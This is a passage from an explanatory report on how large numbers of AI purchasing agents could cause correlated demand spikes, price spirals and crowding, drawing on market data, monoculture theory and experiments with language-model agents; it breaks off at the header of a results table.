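# Systemic risk from autonomous purchasing agents and the lessons of trading circuit breakers

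## What are purchasing agents, and how could they disturb a market?

A purchasing agent is an AI system that selects, orders or pays for something on a user's behalf, with or without a final human click. The products on sale in 2026 combine a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, with a web browser and a means of payment. People use them to buy televisions, flights and takeaway drinks. One agent shopping for one household affects a market about as much as the household would, but very many agents acting on the same information at the same moment could disturb it. Economists call this systemic risk, the risk that many participants' actions together impair a whole market, even if each acts sensibly alone.

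### From instruction to payment

Suppose someone types a request for a 55-inch television, under $500, delivered by Friday. The language model turns the request into conditions it can check (size, price ceiling, date) and may ask for anything missing. It then searches shops and review pages. Its results depend heavily on what shops publish in a form that software can read. For this reason, *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page on Black Friday and Cyber Monday from Forter, a firm that screens online orders for fraud, advises shops to publish structured product data with prices and stock levels. The model compares the candidates with the conditions and chooses one or a shortlist.

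Forter describes two ways that agents place orders. Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok use the shop's web pages as a person would, adding the item to the cart and filling in the forms. ChatGPT's shopping feature and Google's agent mostly use a commerce protocol, an agreed format that connects the agent directly to the shop's checkout. In the last week of November 2026, 80% of the agent orders that Forter saw went through shops' own pages, up from 15% in early September, before Muse arrived.

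Payment is the last step. In the scheme described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never has access to the real card details, and every purchase requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. A payment token replaces the card number.

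Some agents stop after comparing products and recommending one, leaving a person to place the order. Others go on to order and pay, either after an approval like the one above or without any approval. In the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England judged that consumers had so far mainly used agents for recommendations. Breeden also noted that technology firms, payment systems and merchants were working to automate the final step, so that a user could ask an agent to refill the fridge.

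Requiring a person to approve each purchase slows the purchase and gives that person a chance to refuse. It does much less to make buyers' decisions independent of one another. If a hundred thousand people receive the same suggestion within an hour and nearly all of them tap "approve", the shop still gets close to a hundred thousand orders.

Some agents also start work without a new instruction. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's December 2026 announcement about its personal agents, called Dots, gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought one. The Dot detects the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Because the price change triggers the agent, a single cut could in principle bring in refund requests from every owner whose agent is watching.

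### What buyers stand to gain

There is a serious economic case for purchasing agents. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argued that agents could dramatically reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who proposed in 1937 that such transaction costs shape how firms and markets are organised. In their account, users weigh the quality of a decision against the effort it takes. Many people, for example, would accept a slightly worse television if it saved them an evening of shopping.

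LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes the practical uses of agents, drawing on interviews with two of the researchers. An agent can compare thousands of options, bargain with several sellers at once and keep watching a market for as long as the user likes. Chores that were never worth the trouble, such as comparing insurance policies or negotiating a lease, become worth doing. Peyman Shahidi said people hire human intermediaries because they are cheaper than doing the job oneself, know more, or have done the same deal many times before, and that agents fill the same role. This suggests that agents would help most with housing, insurance and job search.

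The buyer's share of the gain depends on who supplies the agent. The researchers use the term "bowling-shoe" agent for one that a shopping platform lends to its customers, and "bring-your-own" agent for one that the user controls and carries from site to site. A bowling-shoe agent is convenient, but the platform has a reason to steer it towards its own products.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect new frictions, including congestion and price obfuscation (sellers making the true price harder to find), and they leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question. The benefits they describe are predictions from economic theory, not measurements of shopping. The thorough search that brings benefits can also create risks. People who find searching tedious give up early and buy from different familiar shops, so their orders scatter, whereas agents that all search the whole market can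 all arrive at the same seller.

### How much agents were buying by December 2026

Counts of users are far higher than counts of purchases. Meta released Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026, and six weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told analysts that more than 10 million people had set one up. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that a quarter of them used it daily and that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200. Spending in the first week exceeded expectations by so much that it ran into credit limits, which Meta had to work with Stripe, its payment processor, to raise.

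OpenAI launched Dots for Pro subscribers in September and added the Wallet for American Pro users on 13 November. On 2 December it opened Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and extended the Wallet to Plus users in the United States (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). OpenAI puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Many of them use it to research products, but the figure does not show how many let an agent pay.

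In China, Alibaba built shopping into its chatbot, Qwen. When a user asks for a milk tea, Qwen suggests drinks from nearby shops, but the user chooses one and approves the payment with one tap in Alipay, Alibaba's payment app. The research firm QuestMobile counted more than 73.5 million Qwen users on 7 February 2026, during a drinks giveaway that swamped some shops, according to Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile* (2026). Daily use fell after the holiday.

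Measured purchases by AI agents are tiny by comparison. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about $20 million for agents' orders recorded by Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is one two-thousandth of the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe handled over the same days of 2025. *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (Adobe, 2026) puts American online spending in that evening's peak hours at roughly $17.5 million a minute, so Stripe's four-day agent total equals about seventy seconds of it. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed about one order in 6,150. Their share of orders should be lower than their share of spending because they place larger orders, which averaged $218 on Forter's network, against $98 for direct purchases.

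Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in Cyber Week 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. Another year of growth at that rate would raise Stripe's figure from one dollar in two thousand to around one in ten, though growth from almost nothing seldom continues at the same rate, and Forter's count covers only merchants that use its service. Three products placed about 90% of the orders it counted in the week to 29 November, with Muse at 53%, Grok at 19% and ChatGPT at 18%.

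Stripe's and Forter's totals do not separate orders that a person approved from orders placed without a human click, and a person approves every Wallet purchase. The number of purchases made without a click is therefore unknown, but it cannot exceed these already small totals. Many shoppers' reluctance to let AI buy for them keeps the number down. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Sellers also limit these purchases. Some retailers ban agents from their sites, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping tool on Amazon.

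At this scale, purchasing agents cannot move consumer spending as a whole, but they could still disrupt a small part of it. Stripe's $20 million divided by Forter's average order is roughly 90,000 orders, which is a negligible share of a holiday weekend's sales but a large number if they are all for the same toy.

### Some vocabulary from the stock exchange

Much of the evidence on automated trading that goes wrong comes from securities markets, where exchanges keep an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. Suppose the book for one company's shares has offers to sell 100 at $10.00, 200 at $10.05, 50 at $10.50 and 100 at $12.00. Someone who wants 100 shares at once pays $10.00 each. Someone who wants 400 at once buys all 350 shares offered below $12.00 and the other 50 at $12.00. The latest traded price has then risen by a fifth, even though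 nothing about the company has changed.

Liquidity is a market's capacity to absorb orders without a large change in price, and the book in this example has little of it. Market makers are traders who add liquidity by continuously offering both to buy and to sell. They earn the small gap between their two prices, but they can lose heavily when prices move fast. They then have a strong reason to withdraw their offers, which leaves few orders in the book just when other people most need to trade.

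In a feedback loop, the result of an action prompts further action. If a falling share price triggers automatic sell orders, those orders push the price lower and trigger more selling. In a flash crash, like the one in American shares in May 2010, prices fall very fast and then largely recover soon afterwards. Exchanges guard against these crashes with circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically pause or restrict trading when prices cross a set threshold.

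An ordinary shop posts a price and keeps a stock of goods, with no order book or market makers. The stock absorbs orders, as liquidity does on an exchange, so a warehouse with 10,000 televisions can easily fill an order for 400. When the stock runs out, the shop usually just stops selling, and the price jumps only if a person or pricing software raises it. Anyone who applies findings about exchanges to shopping therefore has to argue that they carry over.

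### Three ways for ordinary purchases to go wrong together

The examples that follow are invented. A *correlated demand spike* is a sudden surge of orders from buyers whose purchases would normally average out. Suppose a review site names one air purifier the best under $200. On a smoky morning, half a million agents told to buy a good, cheap purifier all read that page and order that model. The maker has 20,000 in stock, and orders that nobody can fill overload the shops' websites.

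Shops can plan for demand when households decide independently, because their purchases average out, but not when one signal governs them all. If a million households each have an independent 1% chance of buying a purifier on a given day, the shops can expect about 10,000 orders a day, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 300. If all million follow the same signal, the shops might get no orders for 99 days and a million on the hundredth, even though average demand is the same.

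In a *price spiral*, buyers and sellers keep reacting to each other, and the price moves far from any level that could be justified. For example, a seller's software might add 5% to the price of a heater whenever sales speed up, while buyers' agents are set to buy at once if the price starts to climb. Each rise triggers more orders, which trigger another rise, and after 23 rounds the heater costs three times what it did that morning. Prices can also spiral downwards if agents delay buying while a price is falling and sellers keep cutting it to attract orders.

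A *runaway chain of automated transactions* is a sequence in which each completed transaction triggers the next, without a person deciding on any of them. For example, a retailer's agent might return 500 phone cases because a rival supplier has become cheaper, and the original supplier's agent might respond with a discount. The discount triggers a new order, the rival's agent cuts its own price, and the cases go back and forth until a person notices the shipping costs. The price may hardly change, but the volume of pointless trade does harm. Chains like this require automation on both sides of the deal, which is on its way. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a consumer's agent deal directly with a business's agent.

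All three failures can happen among honest buyers and sellers, whereas fraud involves someone who means to cheat, and the defence is to identify that person. One agent's bad purchase also differs from these failures, because the loss falls on one user, who can return the goods and trust the agent less next time. The distinction is less clear when a million people use the same faulty model, because a million identical bad purchases on one afternoon are a correlated demand spike, whatever caused them.

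*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a late-2025 essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, discusses a book he co-wrote. It argues that an agent that books the wrong flights is a lesson for its owner, but that the larger danger is a cascade among millions or billions of agents, "each doing exactly what it's meant to", whose actions combine in ways nobody could predict. The essay opens with an imagined disaster in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a big internet provider, and companies' agents automatically rent servers from its competitors. The competitors' agents mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack and shut customers out. Firms fall back on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and the power companies' agents impose blackouts. Meanwhile, retail investors' agents, set up to exploit unusual price movements, throw the stock market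 into confusion.

The essayist calls the story fiction and expects experts to dispute its details, so it describes a mechanism but is not evidence that the mechanism is likely. The story does not involve shopping, but it does show that a cascade can occur among agents with little in common. The cloud, power and trading agents have different jobs and instructions, and the trouble spreads because each one's output is another's input. A correlated demand spike, by contrast, requires agents that make similar choices.

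## How similar are the choices that different agents make?

Computer scientists call it monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, data or rule. The word comes from farming, where a single pathogen can ruin a region that grows only one crop, so the usual worry is about a rare shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that even without a shock, a shared algorithm can make everyone's decisions worse on average, even if it is more accurate than what each of them would have used alone.

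### A better algorithm with worse results

Their model has two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, without knowing the candidates' true worth. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

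If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires last always gets the algorithm's second choice. With an independent ranking, it would often get its own first choice, because the rival would often have hired someone else. When the two rankings are equally accurate, the benefit of an independent ranking is the probability that they disagree about the top candidate, multiplied by the average amount by which the firm's first choice is better than its second in those cases. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has filled one of two posts. It can hire the runner-up for the other, or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. Meeting again is better under some natural models of ranking error.

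Suppose a firm's rival already uses the algorithm. The firm should keep its own ranking if the algorithm is only as accurate as its own evaluators, and switch if the algorithm is nearly perfect. At some level of accuracy in between, the firm does equally well either way. But at that level, a firm that keeps its own ranking does better if its rival does the same, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm than if both did. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than that, each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if neither had.

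The proof needs two conditions. The first is that when independent rankings disagree about the top candidate, a firm's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second is that a weaker competitor leaves better candidates behind. The proof also assumes that one buyer's choice makes the item unavailable to the other. This is true of flats and second-hand cars, but not of identical televisions in a shop that stocks 10,000 of them, until the stock runs low.

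Later work suggests that the loss is usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the loss stays modest as long as firms can choose rationally whether to adopt the shared technology. A shared system can even outperform separate ones if it averages the firms' separate estimates. However, these findings concern the quality of choices. A shared system that picks better air purifiers still sends every buyer to the same purifier, so it could improve the average purchase and still exhaust the stock.

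### Why a small correlation is enough

A standard formula shows how far correlated demand can swing from day to day. Suppose N agents each buy a product on a given day with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' decisions is ρ (zero if they are independent, one if they always do the same thing). Each decision has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of agents adds a further term in proportion to ρ. Total demand then has

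variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If 100,000 agents each have a 1% chance of buying on a given day, average demand is 1,000 orders a day. If they decide independently, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is about 31 orders. If the correlation ρ between any two agents' decisions is 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 995. The increase is so large because each of the almost five billion pairs of agents adds a little to the variance. Even a correlation of one in 100,000 is enough to double the variance.

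Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.01 by watching two agents. They would both buy on about two days in 10,000, instead of the one day expected if they chose independently. Yet this correlation could arise if all the agents shared a probability of buying that changed from day to day. On 99 days out of 100, each agent has a 0.9% chance of buying, and the shop gets about 900 orders. On the hundredth day, the chance is 10.9%, and the shop gets about 10,900 orders.

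In this example, the standard deviation of demand stays close to the average however many agents there are, whereas independent demand becomes steadier relative to its average as the number of buyers grows. The risk to shops therefore depends on whether the correlation between real agents' choices is closer to zero or to 0.01. No experiment has measured that directly for purchases, but several have measured parts of it.

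### What agents bought in a mock store

The most detailed evidence about shopping comes from *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025). They built a mock online store whose results page showed eight products of one kind, in two rows of four, with prices, ratings and review counts. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. An agent saw a screenshot of the page and put one product in the cart, with instructions to choose something good for "a typical person" who had stated no particular requirements. The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

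To measure market shares, the researchers ran 1,000 trials in each category, changing only the products' positions each time. An even split would have given each product 12.5%. Claude chose the Fitbit Inspire watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose it about 25% of the time. Some brands, including Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers, received no selections.

Shares this concentrated are bad for Arrow, but they do not by themselves cause surges. If 45% of agents buy the same watch every day, and each decides independently, ρ is zero and the maker can plan for the demand. Surges come from changes that shift many agents' choices at once, so they depend on how agents react when something on the page changes.

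The team tested this with 500 more scenarios per category, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then fitted a standard choice model, which gives each product a score. A product's chance of selection is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all eight products' scores. The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for the price cut follow from the published price coefficients.

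| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Store adds an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Store adds a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price falls by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

The models differ a good deal in how strongly they react but hardly at all in the direction of the reaction. Direction matters more for correlated demand. If a store moves its "Overall Pick" badge from one lamp to another, agents running on any of the three models will shift towards the new lamp on the same day, and Gemini's will shift further than the others.

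Position on the page is the clearest exception. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to select it. Position effects persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain text list, and mostly persisted when they told the models to ignore position.

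Affonso (2026) argues in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* that people's biases vary from one shopper to the next, whereas AI agents repeat the same biases millions of times and so give sellers a single predictable target. The paper's simulation assumes this uniformity by using one fixed set of biases for all the agents. The column results suggest that sellers would instead have several targets, one for each widely used model.

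Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with a single right answer. They showed agents eight products that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to pick the cheaper one in 63.7% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 0.5%. GPT-4o failed in 25.8% and GPT-4.1 in 9.3%. These improvements help buyers, but they also mean that agents from different companies increasingly pick the same item, since agents that make no mistakes all choose the cheapest. A seller who undercuts its rivals by 1% could then receive nearly all the orders.

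The main tests used models from 2025. In a later poster for the same project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues present results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again report that the models differ in their choices and that sales may concentrate on a few sellers.

### A model update as a demand shock

While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The researchers reran part of the experiment with the same products, prices and ratings. The best-selling lamp changed from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the best-selling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa watch's share fell by 25.1%, and the Kenmore washing machine's by 25.6%. The model also went from slightly disfavouring the top row to favouring it.

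An update of this kind is consistent with the variance formula. If each agent chooses independently and at random according to its model's probabilities, demand will stay steady for months, until the company changes those probabilities for everyone. If 100,000 agents each buy one watch a week, an update that moves 25 percentage points of share sends 25,000 weekly orders to different makers, even though the watches haven't changed and the makers had no warning.

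The comparison with quiet periods supports this reading. When the researchers repeated their tests in late September 2025, about seven weeks after the first round, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no statistically significant drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown somewhat stronger, but its other preferences had not changed direction.

Some updates change agents' choices very little. Amplifying, a website that tests which software tools AI coding agents recommend, compared three successive Claude models and found that they agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories. These were recommendations of software, often free, rather than purchases. Still, they suggest that the Gemini result may not be typical, since it comes from one update by one company, tested in one mock store.

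### Do models from different companies agree?

If models from different companies made unrelated choices, the spread of users among companies would dampen any surge, but at present market shares it would not be enough on its own to prevent one. Forter's figures for late November 2026 on the shares of Muse, Grok and ChatGPT suggest that two agent orders picked at random had about a 35% chance of coming from the same product. With no correlation between products, the average correlation across all agents would be about a third of the correlation among agents of the same product. A correlation of 0.03 within each product would therefore be enough to produce the 0.01 in the example above.

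There is decent evidence beyond the mock store that the models differ. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) report in *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* that ChatGPT and Claude recommend different products, although they fail in similar ways. However, Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) lists 28 categories in which seven current model configurations have the same favourite. Models with the same favourite can still differ widely in how often they rank it first. For life insurance, some models put the shared favourite, Policygenius, first every time, while Muse did so only a third of the time.

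In an experiment separate from their market simulations, Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the correlation between language models' decisions when trading shares rather than shopping. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its underlying value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views, and averaged each model's answers over five tries per scenario. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap could explain, because buying underpriced shares and selling overpriced ones tends to correct prices. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

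Pairs of more capable models made more similar choices. A regression on average capability and shared provider explained 47.5% of the variation in similarity between pairs when capability was measured by people's votes between chatbot answers, and 58% when it was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Having the same provider made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures.

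They also estimated how much averaging over many models could reduce the variance. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and even with an unlimited number of models, the variance of the average could not fall below 0.010. The variance of the average follows the demand formula divided by N², so these figures imply a correlation of almost 0.5. Purchasing agents with a correlation close to that would produce enormous swings in demand.

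That number is hard to apply to shopping for several reasons. Averaging five answers removes much of the randomness in a model's behaviour, so single decisions by single agents would be less correlated. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the reported significance is probably overstated. The models' MMLU-Pro scores range from 34.7% for a small Llama model to 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so part of the trend may reflect weak models answering erratically.

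The finding about providers is weaker still. The paper's main text counts seven models, but its appendix lists eight, two from each of four companies. Any seven of these include only three pairs from the same company. That is too few to rule out an effect of sharing a provider, though any effect was not large enough to stand out.

The experiment may in one respect understate the similarity that matters to shops. Ross and colleagues set aside the agents' shared response to a real bargain, because in a securities market that response pushes the price towards its proper level. In a shop, a hundred thousand agents that correctly spot the same bargain still buy up all the stock.

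### Preferences, budgets and memory

Real users differ from one another, which ought to make their agents' orders more varied. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical model of AI shopping, assumes that the AI can use each consumer's preferences and picks the product that suits them best. On that assumption, agents' purchases vary as much as people's tastes.

Agents can follow stated preferences, even when they would have bought something else unprompted. When Allouah and colleagues asked for a product under a price limit, in a given colour or from a given brand, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, 3.8% of the time.

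Preferences that many people share have the opposite effect. In another test, the researchers told agents to ignore position and put price first. Under the ordinary instructions, a 10% price cut raised an agent's odds of choosing a product by roughly 20%. Under the new ones, it raised them by 81% for Claude, 101% for Gemini and 165% for GPT-4.1. If a million people tell their agents to "find me the cheapest", those agents will react to the same discount more strongly and more uniformly than agents with no instructions.

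Budgets could make agents' choices more similar or less. Buyers with a $50 limit and buyers with a $500 limit end up with different products. But people tend to choose round numbers, and a purifier that drops from $205 to $199 becomes eligible at the same moment for everyone who set a limit of $200.

Memory is the least tested of the three. An agent that knows which toothpaste a household usually buys has a reason to ignore the one that is popular this week, and purchase histories differ far more than one-line requests do. The mock store gave agents no purchase history, so its results roughly describe purchases for a new user. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), which reviews the early research, finds signs that agents' demand is more uniform than people's, but describes the consequences for total demand as underexplored. Early agreement may also fade. In the simulated freight market of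 *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), agents agreed almost completely at the start, and whether they kept agreeing depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded.

Even strong personal preferences affect which product an agent buys much more than when it buys. Suppose the half a million agents shopping for an air purifier on that smoky morning had varied tastes and split their orders equally among eight models. Each maker would receive 62,500 orders, and a maker with 20,000 in stock would still run out.

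## When do similar agents all rush to the same seller?

On that smoky morning, the best purifier for one agent depended on what the other agents were buying. If a model has 20,000 units in stock, choosing it helps only the first 20,000 buyers. An agent that compares only prices, ratings and delivery dates will miss this, because product pages don't show how many other agents are about to choose the same model.

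### The El Farol bar and the minority game

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this kind of problem into a puzzle in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Suppose 100 people each decide separately whether to go to the bar on Thursday, and the evening is fun only if 60 or fewer turn up. A forecast that everyone trusts will be wrong. If they all expect 40 people, all 100 go, and if they all expect 80, nobody does.

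In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the puzzle into the minority game. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. A rule for picking the winning side works only while few players use it, because once most players follow it, they all choose the same side and make it the crowded one.

People who can't coordinate can still do reasonably well by choosing at random. If each of the 100 goes to El Farol with probability 0.6, attendance averages 60. The bar is too full on a little under half of nights, but rarely by more than ten people, because independent decisions mostly cancel out.

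Shopping resembles the El Farol problem only when something can run out, such as concert tickets, delivery slots or a discounted television.

### Sixteen agents and two servers

The most detailed experiment on this problem with current language models used computing jobs rather than purchases. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each of 16 agents one job to run on either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. The agents chose simultaneously, could not communicate, and were told to finish their own job before a deadline. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones it accepted, and the rejected agents had to try again.

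In one version, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. All 16 first chose server A, which accepted six. The ten rejected agents saw that B had been idle and all switched to it, but B accepted only two. The remaining eight saw that B had been overloaded while A was idle, so they all returned to A, and the final two jobs had to wait for a fourth round. With perfect coordination, the group could have finished all 16 jobs in two rounds. All 12 groups the researchers ran went through the same four-round sequence.

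The request counts that the agents saw were accurate, and it was reasonable for any one agent to move to the empty server. The trouble came from a feedback loop in which each move by the crowd changed the counts, which then prompted its next move. When the researchers hid the counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the groups finished sooner.

Hiding information can also do harm. In another version, server A broke down and then recovered, but the official status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable, so the request counts were the only public sign that A was working. In one set of runs, agents on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 19.8% of deadlines when they could see the counts and 74.0% when they could not. Similarly, a shop that stopped showing stock levels might prevent some rushes but leave other buyers unaware that a product was back.

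A later test looked at a single decision, without the back-and-forth. Nine agents had unfinished jobs and one round left, and all received the same true message that server A had just processed a request successfully. A could take six jobs and B two, so seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. Four of the five models tested sent all or nearly all of their agents to A and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many agents to B and completed 4.88 jobs on average.

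Choosing A was a poor decision even for an agent that cared only about its own job. If the other eight agents go to A, the ninth has a two-in-three chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. Telling the agents that nine jobs remained did not solve the problem, and Claude Haiku still chose A every time.

The agents had identical prompts, so each decision was a draw from the same set of probabilities. Ezaki and colleagues calculated that nine such agents would do best if each chose A with a probability of about 74%, completing 7.40 jobs on average. No model managed that after receiving the shared message.

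### What a random number can do

The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other, each received a different one. The numbers came from the same list and appeared equally often in both conditions, so the only difference was how the researchers distributed them among the groups. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

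| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol's agents completed fewer jobs when their choices were correlated, even though their average preference barely changed. They sent 160 of 216 requests to server A when they shared a number and 158 when they did not, but completed two more jobs per round without the shared number. In a related test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and usually did when it was higher, so agents that share a number tend to switch to B together. In seven of the 24 groups with a shared number, most of the agents chose B, and the group completed only two to four jobs.

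Claude Haiku ignored the numbers until the researchers gave it a rule. When they told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A, Haiku and Sol both followed this rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A looser rule, which sent agents with low numbers to B and let the rest choose, helped Haiku but reduced Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of Luna's free agents also moved to B.

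Sending every agent the same message does not seem to break up a crowd, even when the message warns about crowding. The same team's *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) gave agents route advice along with a warning that other drivers might follow it. The agents all reacted to the warning in the same way, and the congestion continued. The team's *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) asked groups of agents to take part in a task at a target rate. Agents that shared an identifier tended to make the same decision, while private random numbers brought the results close to independent choice.

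The format of information can matter as much as its content. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle and let each move after reading where the others were. The agents were not told to gather. With the stronger of two movement settings, agents running GPT-5.4 mini gathered in every run when they read a short numerical summary of the positions, and in none when they read a histogram. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. If purchasing agents are similarly sensitive, changing the format of a shop's product data could start or stop a rush, and the effect might differ between models.

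Crowding onto one server wastes nothing if that server can handle the crowd. Suppose n jobs are waiting, the servers can process a and b jobs per round, and h rounds remain. If everyone chooses the first server, the number of jobs lost unnecessarily is

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}.

With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. The loss is zero with six jobs, or with nine jobs and a second round. Claude Haiku's results matched these predictions exactly. So a rush on a shop does little damage if the stock covers it or if buyers can wait for the next delivery. It does the most damage when the product is scarce and the deadline is close, as with air purifiers during a wildfire.

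These experiments differ from real purchasing in ways that limit what we can conclude from them. The agents in the single-decision test had the same instructions and no users with their own tastes, which probably made them more alike than real purchasing agents would be. They also had only two options and no prices. On the other hand, the servers could accept new jobs every round, whereas a sold-out product may take weeks to return.

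### How many agents can share a good strategy?

Spotting a neglected seller gives an agent's owner an advantage only while most other agents overlook that seller. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) calculated how many agents can share such an advantage before it turns into a loss. In their version of the minority game, ordinary agents slightly favour the same side, each choosing it with probability ½ + ε. Agents running a stronger model detect this bias and choose the other side with probability q.

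Suppose ε = 0.1, q = 0.8, and 20 of 100 agents run the stronger model. On average, 48 of the 80 ordinary agents choose the left side and 32 choose the right, while 4 of the 20 strong agents choose the left and 16 choose the right. That makes 52 on the left and 48 on the right, so most of the strong agents win. With 30 strong agents, the totals become 48 on the left and 52 on the right, so most of the strong agents lose because they have overcrowded the side they expected to be emptier.

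The break-even point is where the two groups' pulls cancel out. An ordinary agent adds 2ε, on average, to the left side's lead, and a strong agent subtracts 2q − 1. If f is the share of strong agents, the pulls balance when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, which gives

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

With these values, f* is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. A more reliable model lowers the threshold, because its users move together more consistently. With q = 1, f* falls to 1/6.

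Chong and colleagues call this the herding benchmark because it assumes that strong agents ignore one another. They compare it with a sharing benchmark, where strong agents split between the two sides as well as possible. The two benchmarks give the same result below f*. Above f*, strong agents keep a shrinking advantage if they share, but do worse than ordinary agents if they herd.

Purchasing agents still place too few orders for any one of them to be near such a threshold across retail as a whole. But the relevant share is of the buyers competing for a particular item. If a limited release of trainers attracts mostly agents, and half of those agents run on one product, that product could already be past the threshold.

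The team tested the benchmarks in a pilot with 11 agents, some running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the recent winning sides and its own record. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. The table shows the Pro agents' average score per round minus the Flash-Lite agents' average. In the last column, every agent also received a private random number each round, which it could use or ignore.

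| Pro agents out of 11 | Herding prediction | Sharing prediction | Measured | Measured with random numbers |
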